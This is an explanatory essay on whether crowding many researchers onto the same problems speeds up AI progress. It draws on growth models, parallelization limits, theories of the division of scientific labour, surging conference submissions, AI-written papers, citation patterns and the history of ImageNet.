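# Does frontier AI research advance faster when many researchers work on the same problems at once?

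## How more researchers could speed up progress, and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people need thought for, such as recognising an object in a photograph, translating a page or proving a theorem. Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values. A program runs many examples through the network, measures the errors and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, usually using a collection of writing that includes much of the public web. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on such systems.

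Researchers in this field often converge on the same problem. A promising result or a new test attracts teams from many universities and companies at once, papers multiply, and the reported results improve. This looks like fast progress, and sometimes it is. Judging whether it is requires a stated measure and its rate of progress, meaning how much it improves per unit of time. Acceleration is a rise in that rate. If a field's scores climb two points a year, rise ten points in one spring, and then go back to climbing two points a year, the field has made a welcome jump but has not accelerated.

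### Papers, scores and efficiency

Researchers usually measure progress by comparing systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, for example, has questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that first place on a leaderboard brings a company press attention, investors and customers, and is a milestone in a researcher's career. These rewards partly explain why many researchers work on the same benchmarks.

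A higher score shows that some system does better on the tasks tested, but not why. The lab may have found a better method, or it may have trained a larger model on more data with more compute, which improves performance quite predictably. Scores also have an upper limit, so a system that answers 60 percent of questions correctly cannot double its score. A move from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors but raises the score by only one point.

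Algorithmic efficiency separates improvements in methods from increases in compute. It measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method took 1,000 hours on some chip to reach a certain score and this year's takes 500 hours on the same chip, efficiency has doubled. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) illustrates this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. A chart in the paper tracks how much less computation newer versions need to play as well as older ones. Efficiency rises gradually through many small gains, with some fluctuation, then jumps in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks.

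Paper counts measure progress less directly than either of these. If ten groups publish the same trick in the same month, the count rises by ten even though the field has learned only one thing. Paper counts work better as a rough measure of how many people have joined a field, but that depends on how broadly the field is defined. The effort behind chess programs, for example, could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

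### Fundamental, incremental and apparent gains

Reported improvements on a benchmark can be of three kinds. A fundamental advance is a new idea whose benefit holds up under fair re-testing and carries over to other tasks, larger models or later systems. An incremental improvement is a real gain from tuning, combining or borrowing known methods. An apparent gain is a reported improvement that disappears under fair re-testing.

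Incremental improvements can add up to a large gain. Two dozen changes that each raise efficiency by 3 percent will roughly double it if their effects multiply. A single incremental improvement can also be large. The most conspicuous leap in Stockfish's history came in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, which were already a familiar technique. Incremental improvements differ from fundamental advances in novelty and reach, and the size of a gain is a poor guide to either.

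A method can appear to be an improvement without being one. A team may spend weeks tuning its own method but run the older one with default settings. It may adjust a system so closely to one set of test questions that the improvement vanishes on new ones. Or it may be lucky, since two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different scores. Crowding especially worsens this last problem. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and ten teams each try a change that does nothing. The best of the ten results will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. With a hundred teams, it will be about 2.5 points above. If only the best result is published, the reported improvement grows with the number of teams, even though none of the changes had any effect.

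An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component of a system to measure what that component contributes. It can expose some of these cases if someone runs it enough times.

### The growth equation

Economists have a compact way to describe how research effort turns into progress. Erdil and colleagues trace it to a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones, and researchers have since applied versions of it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine:

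proportional progress per year = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level that a technology has reached, such as its algorithmic efficiency, and R is the research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant c only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures parallelizability, or how far people can split research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same equation to AI research and gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: deleting duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

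If A improves by 10 percent a year in a field where λ = 0.5 and β = 1, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the rate to 20 percent, because the square root of four is two. The rate then falls as A grows. After five years A has doubled, so the factor A^(−1) has halved and the rate is back to 10 percent, even with four times the original staff. With the original staff, A would have taken ten years to double, and the rate would by then have fallen to 5 percent.

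Suppose the extra researchers leave after two years. In Tadepalli's cumulative form of the equation, the level reached depends only on the running total of R^λ. Two years at four times the effort add as much to this total as four ordinary years, so by the time the newcomers leave, the field is where it would otherwise have been two years later, and it continues from there. Progress is then about 7 percent a year, against 8 percent had the surge never happened, because the newcomers have used up ideas that the original staff would have found anyway. The two-year lead took extra labour equal to six years of the original staff's work, and the surge has not permanently raised the rate of progress. If the field was going to grow anyway, the lead shrinks over time, because later, larger cohorts would have covered the same ground faster.

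Research effort has to keep growing to hold the rate steady. With the values above, it would have to quadruple each time A doubled. Real technologies can need much less growth than that. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. At one doubling every two years or so, density doubled about twenty times over that period, so the number of researchers grew by roughly 15 percent per doubling. In the equation, that makes β about a fifth of λ.

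The ratio of β to λ matters a good deal for how long a surge in researchers speeds up progress. If β is a fifth of λ, and a field quadruples its researchers and keeps them, progress stays faster than before until A has grown about a thousandfold. The speedup is temporary in theory, but it could then outlast most careers. Its length depends on numbers that differ from one technology to another and are hard to estimate.

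Bloom and colleagues' broader conclusion, that ideas are getting harder to find more or less everywhere, is disputed. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, but that firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had declined. On this account, researchers still produce ideas at a healthy pace, but something later in the process has weakened. This argument depends on how well patents measure ideas, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents with no change in the research. Counting papers as ideas in AI research raises the same problem.

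For λ, Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies of research spending, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort, known as the "stepping on toes" effect. But they acknowledge that such estimates are weak. Often, no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is probably because the measures are poor, not because researchers make no difference. The measures omit ideas from neighbouring fields and the growing supply of compute for experiments, and they count a new recruit the same as an average veteran.

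Tadepalli takes the last point further, arguing that if R is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must be equivalent to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT language models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection is a fair caution when many researchers rush into a popular topic, because the newcomers are seldom equivalent to those who started it.

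### Searching in parallel

The growth equation suits a technology that improves bit by bit. A simpler model is more natural for problems that depend on a single discovery. In this model, a team has the same small chance of success every week, so small that it needs 30 years on average. If N teams work independently and one success is enough, the expected wait falls to 1/N of that. Ten teams need three years on average. The chance of an answer within a decade rises from 28 percent with one team to 96 percent with ten.

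When a solution needs several ideas and everyone shares what they find, a crowd can do better still. Suppose a solution takes three separate ideas, which may come in any order, and each team has one such idea every 30 years on average. A lone team then has about a 0.5 percent chance of finishing within ten years, while ten teams that pool their ideas have about a 65 percent chance. When a lone team is this unlikely to succeed, extra teams raise the chance more than proportionally. Here, ten times the effort makes success more than a hundred times as likely, which is the best case for crowding in any of these models.

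Both calculations assume that the teams succeed or fail independently. If all ten teams pursue the same approach, and it has a 60 percent chance of being a dead end, they all face that same risk of failing together, and adding more teams doesn't lower it. Even if the approach can work, teams that run the same experiments in the same order duplicate each other's work.

Some steps must also wait for others. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how this limits the gain from adding workers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the law in a simplified model of people working with AI systems. If a share p of a job can run in parallel, N workers finish the job 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one. When a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than five times as fast. The paper also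 discusses Brooks's law, an observation from software projects. New people on a late project also have to talk to one another, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the headcount, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, have argued over whether people working on such a young problem "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. The pessimists observe that each gifted newcomer tends to start in a new direction. Helpers might make a pioneer twice as fast, but a fifth pioneer does little for the other four. In the extreme case, every direction would lead to a solution after 30 years of work, so no number of pioneers would produce one sooner than 30 years after the first began.

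The obvious reply is that nobody knows how long the paths are. If their lengths vary as widely as in the model above, ten people on ten separate paths reach the first success as soon as ten people who collaborate perfectly, so it hardly matters that their work doesn't combine. A middle position seems more likely. If each path takes at least ten years, plus an unpredictable wait that averages twenty, then ten pioneers cut the expected time from 30 years to 12, but even a thousand can't cut it below ten. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about a question of fact, namely how much of the work on a given problem is luck and how much is a long apprenticeship that nobody can skip.

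### A ceiling on useful effort

The growth equation sets no such minimum time. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and enough researchers could complete a century's work within hours. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, regards this as a mistake in the standard models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and doubling productivity would probably take several rounds of this.

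Better tools can loosen the constraint. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets people divide, coordinate and recombine research, and proposes that useful effort at any moment equals the research effort available or the amount that the current technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Additional researchers help until that limit is reached, with whatever diminishing returns λ implies. After that, they add nothing until the tools improve, and improving the tools is itself a research problem that takes time.

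Trammell sees two sources of the ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth. A training run is a long chain of calculations in which later steps need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run shorter. The second is that researchers, whether people or AI systems, have to avoid repeating one another, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over the promising directions. Talent alone doesn't solve this second problem. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr, because the copies would all have shared the same biases.

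Trammell is mainly concerned with what happens if AI systems take over AI research and the number of "researchers" grows explosively. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but still faster than technology in general, progress keeps accelerating, though more gently. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing self-reinforcing acceleration.

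The ceiling may not have mattered much so far for crowds of human researchers. Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use that effort. The article does not support this historical judgment with measurements, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. One proposed way to study it is to give the same research problem to larger and larger populations of AI agents and see when adding more stops helping.

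### Who works on what

Whether many researchers end up duplicating each other's work depends partly on how they choose what to work on. Left to their own judgment, they may choose badly as a group even if each of them is reasonable. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) illustrates this with a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. In the story, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

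In one version of the mathematics behind the fable, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's highest possible chance of success and k measures how quickly it approaches that chance as people join. The first few people raise the odds a lot, and the fortieth hardly raises them at all. Suppose 40 chemists can choose between the X-ray method, with a p of 50 percent, and model-building, with a p of 30 percent, and k is 0.1 for both. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. The community then succeeds 49 percent of the time if everybody works on X-rays, and 70 percent of the time if 23 work on X-rays and 17 on models.

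No chemist who cares only about picking the better method will choose to be one of the 17, but the desire for a prize can change that choice. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method with fewer people then gives each of them better odds, so chemists switch to it until nobody gains by moving. With the numbers above, they settle at 27 and 13, and the community succeeds 68 percent of the time, almost as often as under the best possible plan.

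Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this idea to defend the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to a rival who was a week behind. Strevens argues that the rule, though it can look unfair, distributes researchers across competing programmes in a way that benefits society. When too many people work on a fashionable topic, each is less likely to be first, so some of them leave.

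The happy result is fragile, as Kitcher and Strevens both recognise. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. A very large community can get stuck on one such method, because one person switching cannot make the alternative succeed. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can switch and take the graduate students along. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) asks how the priority rule can fall short of its promise. Muldoon and Weisberg raise a more fundamental objection in *Division of Cognitive Labor*. When they slightly weakened two key assumptions of the Kitcher and Strevens models, the scientists in the models behaved quite differently. Kitcher's model assumes that prize-seekers know each method's chances of success and how many colleagues are working on it, which is more than most people know when they pick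 a project.

Singer and Garzino Demo give a real example of a research community that nearly settled on the wrong explanation. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that explanation almost stopped. A few dissenters continued to study it, and in the 1980s they produced the evidence that bacteria were the cause.

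Benchmarks probably weaken the incentive for researchers to spread out across different methods. In Kitcher's molecule example, credit is given only once. A benchmark gives credit each time somebody beats the top score, so a researcher can stay with the popular method, improve it by half a point and still have a paper. Rewarding whoever is first also has a drawback that Kitcher and Strevens leave aside. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that their defence of the priority rule assumes published findings replicate, while the rule systematically discourages replication. A team that spends three months showing that a rival's half-point gain was luck gets no credit for being first.

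## The growth in papers and what crowded fields produce

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. Each conference takes submissions once a year, and volunteer reviewers, many of whom also submit papers, judge which ones to accept. The three best-known general conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by two-thirds and those to ICML doubled. Submissions to the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which covers images and video, grew more slowly.

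| Conference | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,672 | 19,525 | 5,355 (27%) |
| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | 6,552 (27%) |
| CVPR | about 13,000 | 16,092 | 4,089 (25%) |

The 2026 figures are official counts from ICLR, ICML (2026) and the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). The 2025 ICLR figure comes from *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root, and the 2025 ICML figure comes from an outside tally, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025.

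ICLR's 2027 round seems to be far larger. In October 2026, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of about 60,000 submissions and shared a post in which another researcher, Denny Zhou, said this was more than all the rounds from 2013 to 2026 combined. If the figure is close, submissions tripled in a year, even though ICLR had just limited how many papers each author could submit.

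Large language models account for a good part of the crowding. ICLR accepted fewer than 100 papers on them in 2023 and 851 in 2026, according to Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026). Accepted papers on all topics rose from 1,573 to 5,355 over the same period, so the share on language models rose from at most 6 percent to 16 percent.

Acceptances have kept pace with submissions. ICML accepted 27 percent of papers in both years, even though submissions doubled. Either the extra papers were about as good as the rest, or reviewers lowered their standard as submissions grew; otherwise, the share would have fallen. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that space at the venue had a negligible influence on how many papers the chairs accepted. But reviewers may still compare each paper with the others they are reading, so the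 number of accepted papers is weak evidence of whether the extra submissions contain more good ideas.

### Where the extra papers come from

Some of the growth comes from new people. In 2026, 20,456 people registered to attend ICML in person, compared with a little over 8,000 attendees the year before, though the move from Vancouver to Seoul may explain part of the increase. About 20 percent of ICLR's 2026 submissions, or about 3,900 papers, had no author who served as a reviewer, which the organisers treat as a rough sign that a team is new to the field. ICLR received about 7,900 more submissions than in 2025, so newcomers would account for only about half the increase even if they had submitted none the year before. The rest came from teams with at least one established member. Either there were more of these teams than before, or they were writing more papers.

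Reviewers accepted the newcomers' papers at about half the usual rate, not counting those that the organisers rejected without review. ICLR's chairs said many of the newcomers' papers were excellent, but still limited teams of newcomers to one submission per author for 2027. They worried that a fast-growing field can have too few experts to read everything newcomers write.

Resubmission inflates the count further. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, and a withdrawn or rejected paper can go to ICML or NeurIPS a few months later. If every submission had a one-in-four chance of acceptance and nobody gave up, the average paper would go through four rounds, and in a field of steady size three-quarters of the submissions in any round would be resubmissions. Resubmission alone would not make the count double every year, since it multiplies the number of new papers,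 but it does prolong a surge because most of this year's extra papers are resubmitted next year.

Researchers have career reasons to write more papers whether or not they have more to report. Universities and companies use acceptance at major conferences to help decide who gets jobs, grants and compute. ICLR's chairs say that as these have become harder to win, established researchers as well as newcomers feel pressure to publish more. But fewer than 0.2 percent of authors put their names on more than 20 submissions in 2026, and many of those authors had acceptance rates well below average. The chairs set a new limit of 20 papers per author, though they said they find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many.

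A few authors increase the number of papers more directly. ICLR (2025) became aware of possible cases in its 2026 round in which authors had submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper without mentioning the others. Some of these versions may have been paraphrased by a language model.

### Papers written by AI

ICLR's chairs note that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools could do a substantial part of research. The tools have since made it much easier to produce what the chairs call "paper-shaped objects", even for people who cannot check the claims in them.

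Figures from arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, fit this timing. The Insider (2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those last two years. The organisation that runs arXiv says that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare, and since October 2026 it has allowed each author only two submissions a month.

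Comparing one September with another, however, overstates how fast the yearly total is rising, because submissions in September 2026 were about 40 percent above the average of the previous eight months. Between January and September the site received 270,685 manuscripts, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), 30 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

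Measuring how much of this text AI wrote is difficult. NeurIPS (2026) tried it on its position paper track, where authors argue for a view about the field and usually report no new experiments. The 2026 rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through a detector made by the company Pangram. The detector splits each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 75 percent that the window contains AI-generated text. It flagged every window in 273 papers, or 28 percent of submissions, up from 8 percent the year before.

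A paper can score 100 percent even if AI didn't write every word, since a window can trigger the detector when only part of it is AI-generated. The organisers therefore repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers with the top score fell from 28 percent to 2 percent. The lower figure is certainly too low, because when they had ChatGPT write ten position papers from scratch, the 100-word version gave none of them the top score. The true share is somewhere between the two figures, and the organisers settled on lower thresholds combined with other evidence, such as what authors had declared. They rejected 178 papers outright and asked for authors to show how they had written another 123.

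Another reason for caution is that the organisers used only ten samples of text to test how the detector responds to different uses of AI, from proofreading to writing a whole passage. A track for essays also probably attracts more AI writing than tracks for experiments. In a sample from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, only 2 percent of papers got the top score in 2026. But the share of papers in that track with at least half their windows flagged rose from 6 percent to 44 percent in a year, so AI writing is spreading there too. AI writing can't explain much of the earlier growth in accepted papers, because the same detector found AI-generated text in only about 1 percent of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026.

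A detector of this kind measures wording, so a sound experiment described in poor English may get a high score while a worthless paper written by hand gets a low one. Invented references are better evidence that nobody checked the text. ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for citations of papers that do not exist, had at least three people look at each suspect submission, and rejected those where they confirmed the problem. In September 2026, an editor at the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) invited the researchers behind ten papers to discuss them, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor had chosen papers that were already headed for rejection, so the result is weak evidence about typical submissions, but it shows that people can now produce a paper without anyone understanding it.

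### Citations in large fields

Even if every paper were honest and competent, very large numbers of papers might slow a field down, because researchers can read only so much. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. The papers covered 241 subjects, and artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest. Chu and Evans measured each field's size by the number of papers published in it each year, then compared how researchers in small and large fields distributed their citations.

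Citations were distributed more unequally in larger fields. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 44 percent to just over 20 percent.

The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the 50 most-cited papers keep the same order the following year and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, citations to the top 1 percent of papers held steady from year to year, while citations to papers just below them fell about 17 percent annually.

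A new paper was less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 percent if it came out in the same year as many others. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that got there typically took nine years, as readers found and cited it and others followed their references. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it typically took less than one year. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, rose very fast in a field that was already crowded when it appeared in 2017. A good idea that doesn't rise quickly in such a field may have little chance of being found later.

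Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. Readers and reviewers can't consider each new paper on its merits, so they place it by its relation to work they already know. Authors therefore attach their papers to famous ones and avoid ideas that are hard to place. The second is competition among new ideas, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small avalanches run into each other and none spreads far.

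Some direct evidence supports overload. When a field grew tenfold, the same authors became about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 1 percent. The field's current size mattered much more than its size when an author entered it, so a new generation with different habits can't explain the shift.

The main rival explanation is the field's age. A young field may try many directions, settle on a good one, and then grow because it has settled. Its leading papers would then stop changing around the time the number of papers took off, but the crowd would not have caused this. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their analysis cannot rule this out directly. But when they compare fields, controlling for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers is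 associated with an increase of 0.09 in the rank correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

The remaining effect of field size is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 is two tenfold steps, which on this estimate would raise the correlation by 0.18, compared with the raw difference of 0.49. Some of this remaining effect may be statistical. Two papers that would on average draw 10 and 12 citations a year will often swap places by luck, while two that would draw 1,000 and 1,200 almost never will. Larger fields produce more citations, so their rankings would look steadier even if researchers were just as open to new ideas.

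A field can also progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where the most-cited paper in every year since 1982 has been a 1976 description of a way to measure small quantities of protein. Biologists cite it because they use the method, and the field has kept advancing.

### The dispute over disruption scores

Chu and Evans's last measure, disruption, comes closest to the question of whether new ideas replace old ones. It looks at the papers that come after a given paper and sorts them into three groups. Let a be the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, b the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works, and c the number that cite only the works in the list. The score is

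D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

D approaches 1 if later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing its predecessors, and −1 if they always cite them together. A paper with a = 10, b = 30 and c = 60 scores −0.2, which suggests that it added to existing work without displacing it. Chu and Evans found that 49 percent of papers had a positive score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27 percent in fields with 10,000, and 13 percent in fields with 100,000.

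The measure became famous two years later, when Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* that average scores had fallen by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 across a wide range of sciences. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed the reported decline to missing reference lists, which are more common for older papers. If a database has no reference list for a paper, b and c are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Most of the older papers affected did have references, but the database had failed to capture them.

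Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically significant when they leave such papers out, and that the critics' own regression shows this. The two groups still disagree about whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter.

A separate objection would apply even if the records were perfect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, observe that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the score even if the work is no less original. Suppose somebody who cites a paper has a 5 percent chance of also citing any particular work in that paper's reference list. The chance of citing at least one work on the list is 40 percent if it has 10 entries and 87 percent if it has 40, so longer lists alone move papers from group a to group b.

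This also weakens Chu and Evans's disruption results, because large fields are mostly recent, with longer reference lists and probably more complete records. The objection doesn't apply to their findings on unequal citations and slow turnover, which don't use the disruption score. Overall, the citation evidence makes it plausible that crowding helps established ideas stay dominant, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or that it slows the progress of fields as a whole.

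### Races and quality in structural biology

Citations measure how much attention work gets from other researchers, which may have little to do with how good it is. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines quality itself in structural biology. Laboratories in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals expect them to deposit each result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could see how long each project took. It also holds standard technical measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the proposed shape fits the data. Few other fields have data on both speed and quality for thousands of comparable projects.

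Hill and Stein used what scientists could know about a protein before starting a project to predict how much attention its structure would attract. They treated this prediction as a measure of the project's potential. Comparing crowded projects with uncrowded ones directly would be misleading, because a protein may attract many researchers for reasons that also affect the result. Projects with more potential drew more competitors, and teams finished them faster but produced lower-quality structures.

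Important proteins might be harder to work with, which could also explain the poor quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, large publicly supported teams whose mission was to determine and deposit many structures. These scientists had less to gain from being first. Difficult proteins should have been as hard for them as for anyone else, yet the link between high potential and low quality was much weaker in their work. This suggests that racing was a cause of the poor quality, although the groups may have differed from ordinary laboratories in other ways, such as equipment.

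The result complicates Strevens's defence of the priority rule, which was about how credit for being first spreads researchers across projects, because the same reward also affects how long they spend on each one. But the penalty for losing a race is smaller than many scientists fear. In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that losing teams received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners.

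A project can finish faster without speeding up progress in the field. If a team saves two months by publishing a rough structure and another team later spends a year redoing it, the race has wasted more time than it saved. If the rough structure is good enough for everyone who needs it, the two months are a gain. The same trade-off is harder to observe in AI, which has no archive with quality grades for each new training method. Researchers in a rush tend to make less careful comparisons, and later re-tests of some 2025 papers on reasoning models give some idea of the damage.

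### AI tools and the range of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied another way individual and collective interests can diverge. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences had used AI, from early machine learning to recent language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects more than a year earlier.

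Hao and colleagues then converted papers into points in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the space a set of papers covers. Papers that used AI covered about 5 percent less of it than papers that didn't. Later papers citing the same AI-assisted work also engaged with one another 22 percent less. The researchers favour the explanation that AI works best where data are plentiful, so its users gather around problems that already have large datasets.

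The output figure compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and the first group may already have been more ambitious or better funded, so the figure doesn't show that giving an average chemist an AI tool would triple that chemist's output. This problem affects the narrowing less, because ambition alone gives no obvious reason to work on a smaller range of subjects. But the narrowing is also modest. If the tools let scientists do much more work within 95 percent of the former range, science might well benefit overall.

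The worry is greater for problems like those in Kitcher's fable, where almost nobody has chosen the method that would work, because extra output in the popular areas does not help solve them. The study did not cover AI research, but AI researchers face a strong form of the same temptation, since a benchmark gives them a ready-made dataset, a score to beat and many people who will understand the result.

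### What later work builds on

Paper counts still show which topics researchers are moving into, as with the rise of language models at ICLR, but AI writing has made them a worse measure of how many people are working. This affects estimates of λ, the growth equation's measure of parallelizability. If a field's papers double in a year and its rate of progress rises by 20 percent, treating papers as a measure of research effort gives a λ of about 0.26, which means that extra researchers mostly hinder each other. But if effort actually rose by only 20 percent, and the rest of the increase in papers came from resubmissions and machine-written filler, λ is 1 and the extra researchers were fully productive.

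A better sign of an advance is that later researchers start building on something different. Researchers can write conference papers about a false result for a year, but it is unlikely to last long in systems that other people have to make work. This test takes time, and a method may spread because a famous company released good code for it. Citations are an imperfect record of what researchers build on, because authors often cite a famous paper to signal which research community they belong to. Looking at what people put into their systems, and whether performance suffers when they take it out, is more reliable.

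Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was the largest topic at ICLR in 2023, with 95 accepted papers. By 2026 it had 424, which is somewhat faster growth than the conference as a whole, though language models had overtaken it. These counts don't capture a much bigger change that Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a research group at the Russian institute AIRI, described to Kommersant. Researchers used to associate the method mainly with game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it to train language models to follow human preferences, reason and act as agents.

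## Two crowded problems in image recognition: ImageNet and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. In the 2010s, many researchers worked on two problems with these programs. The first was accuracy, tested mainly in a yearly contest that used a collection of photographs called ImageNet. The second was security. An attacker can make even an accurate classifier name the wrong thing by altering a picture very slightly, and researchers wanted classifiers that resist this. Both problems had free datasets and, eventually, public leaderboards. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 92 percent in seven years. Most of the published solutions to the security problem that independent researchers chose to re-test did not work.

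### The contest and the jump of 2012

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs, which workers recruited online sorted into over 20,000 categories. The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories. Every team trained its system on the same roughly 1.2 million photographs, then used it to label a separate set whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A system could make five guesses for each image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

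| Year | Winning error rate | Fall from the previous year | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

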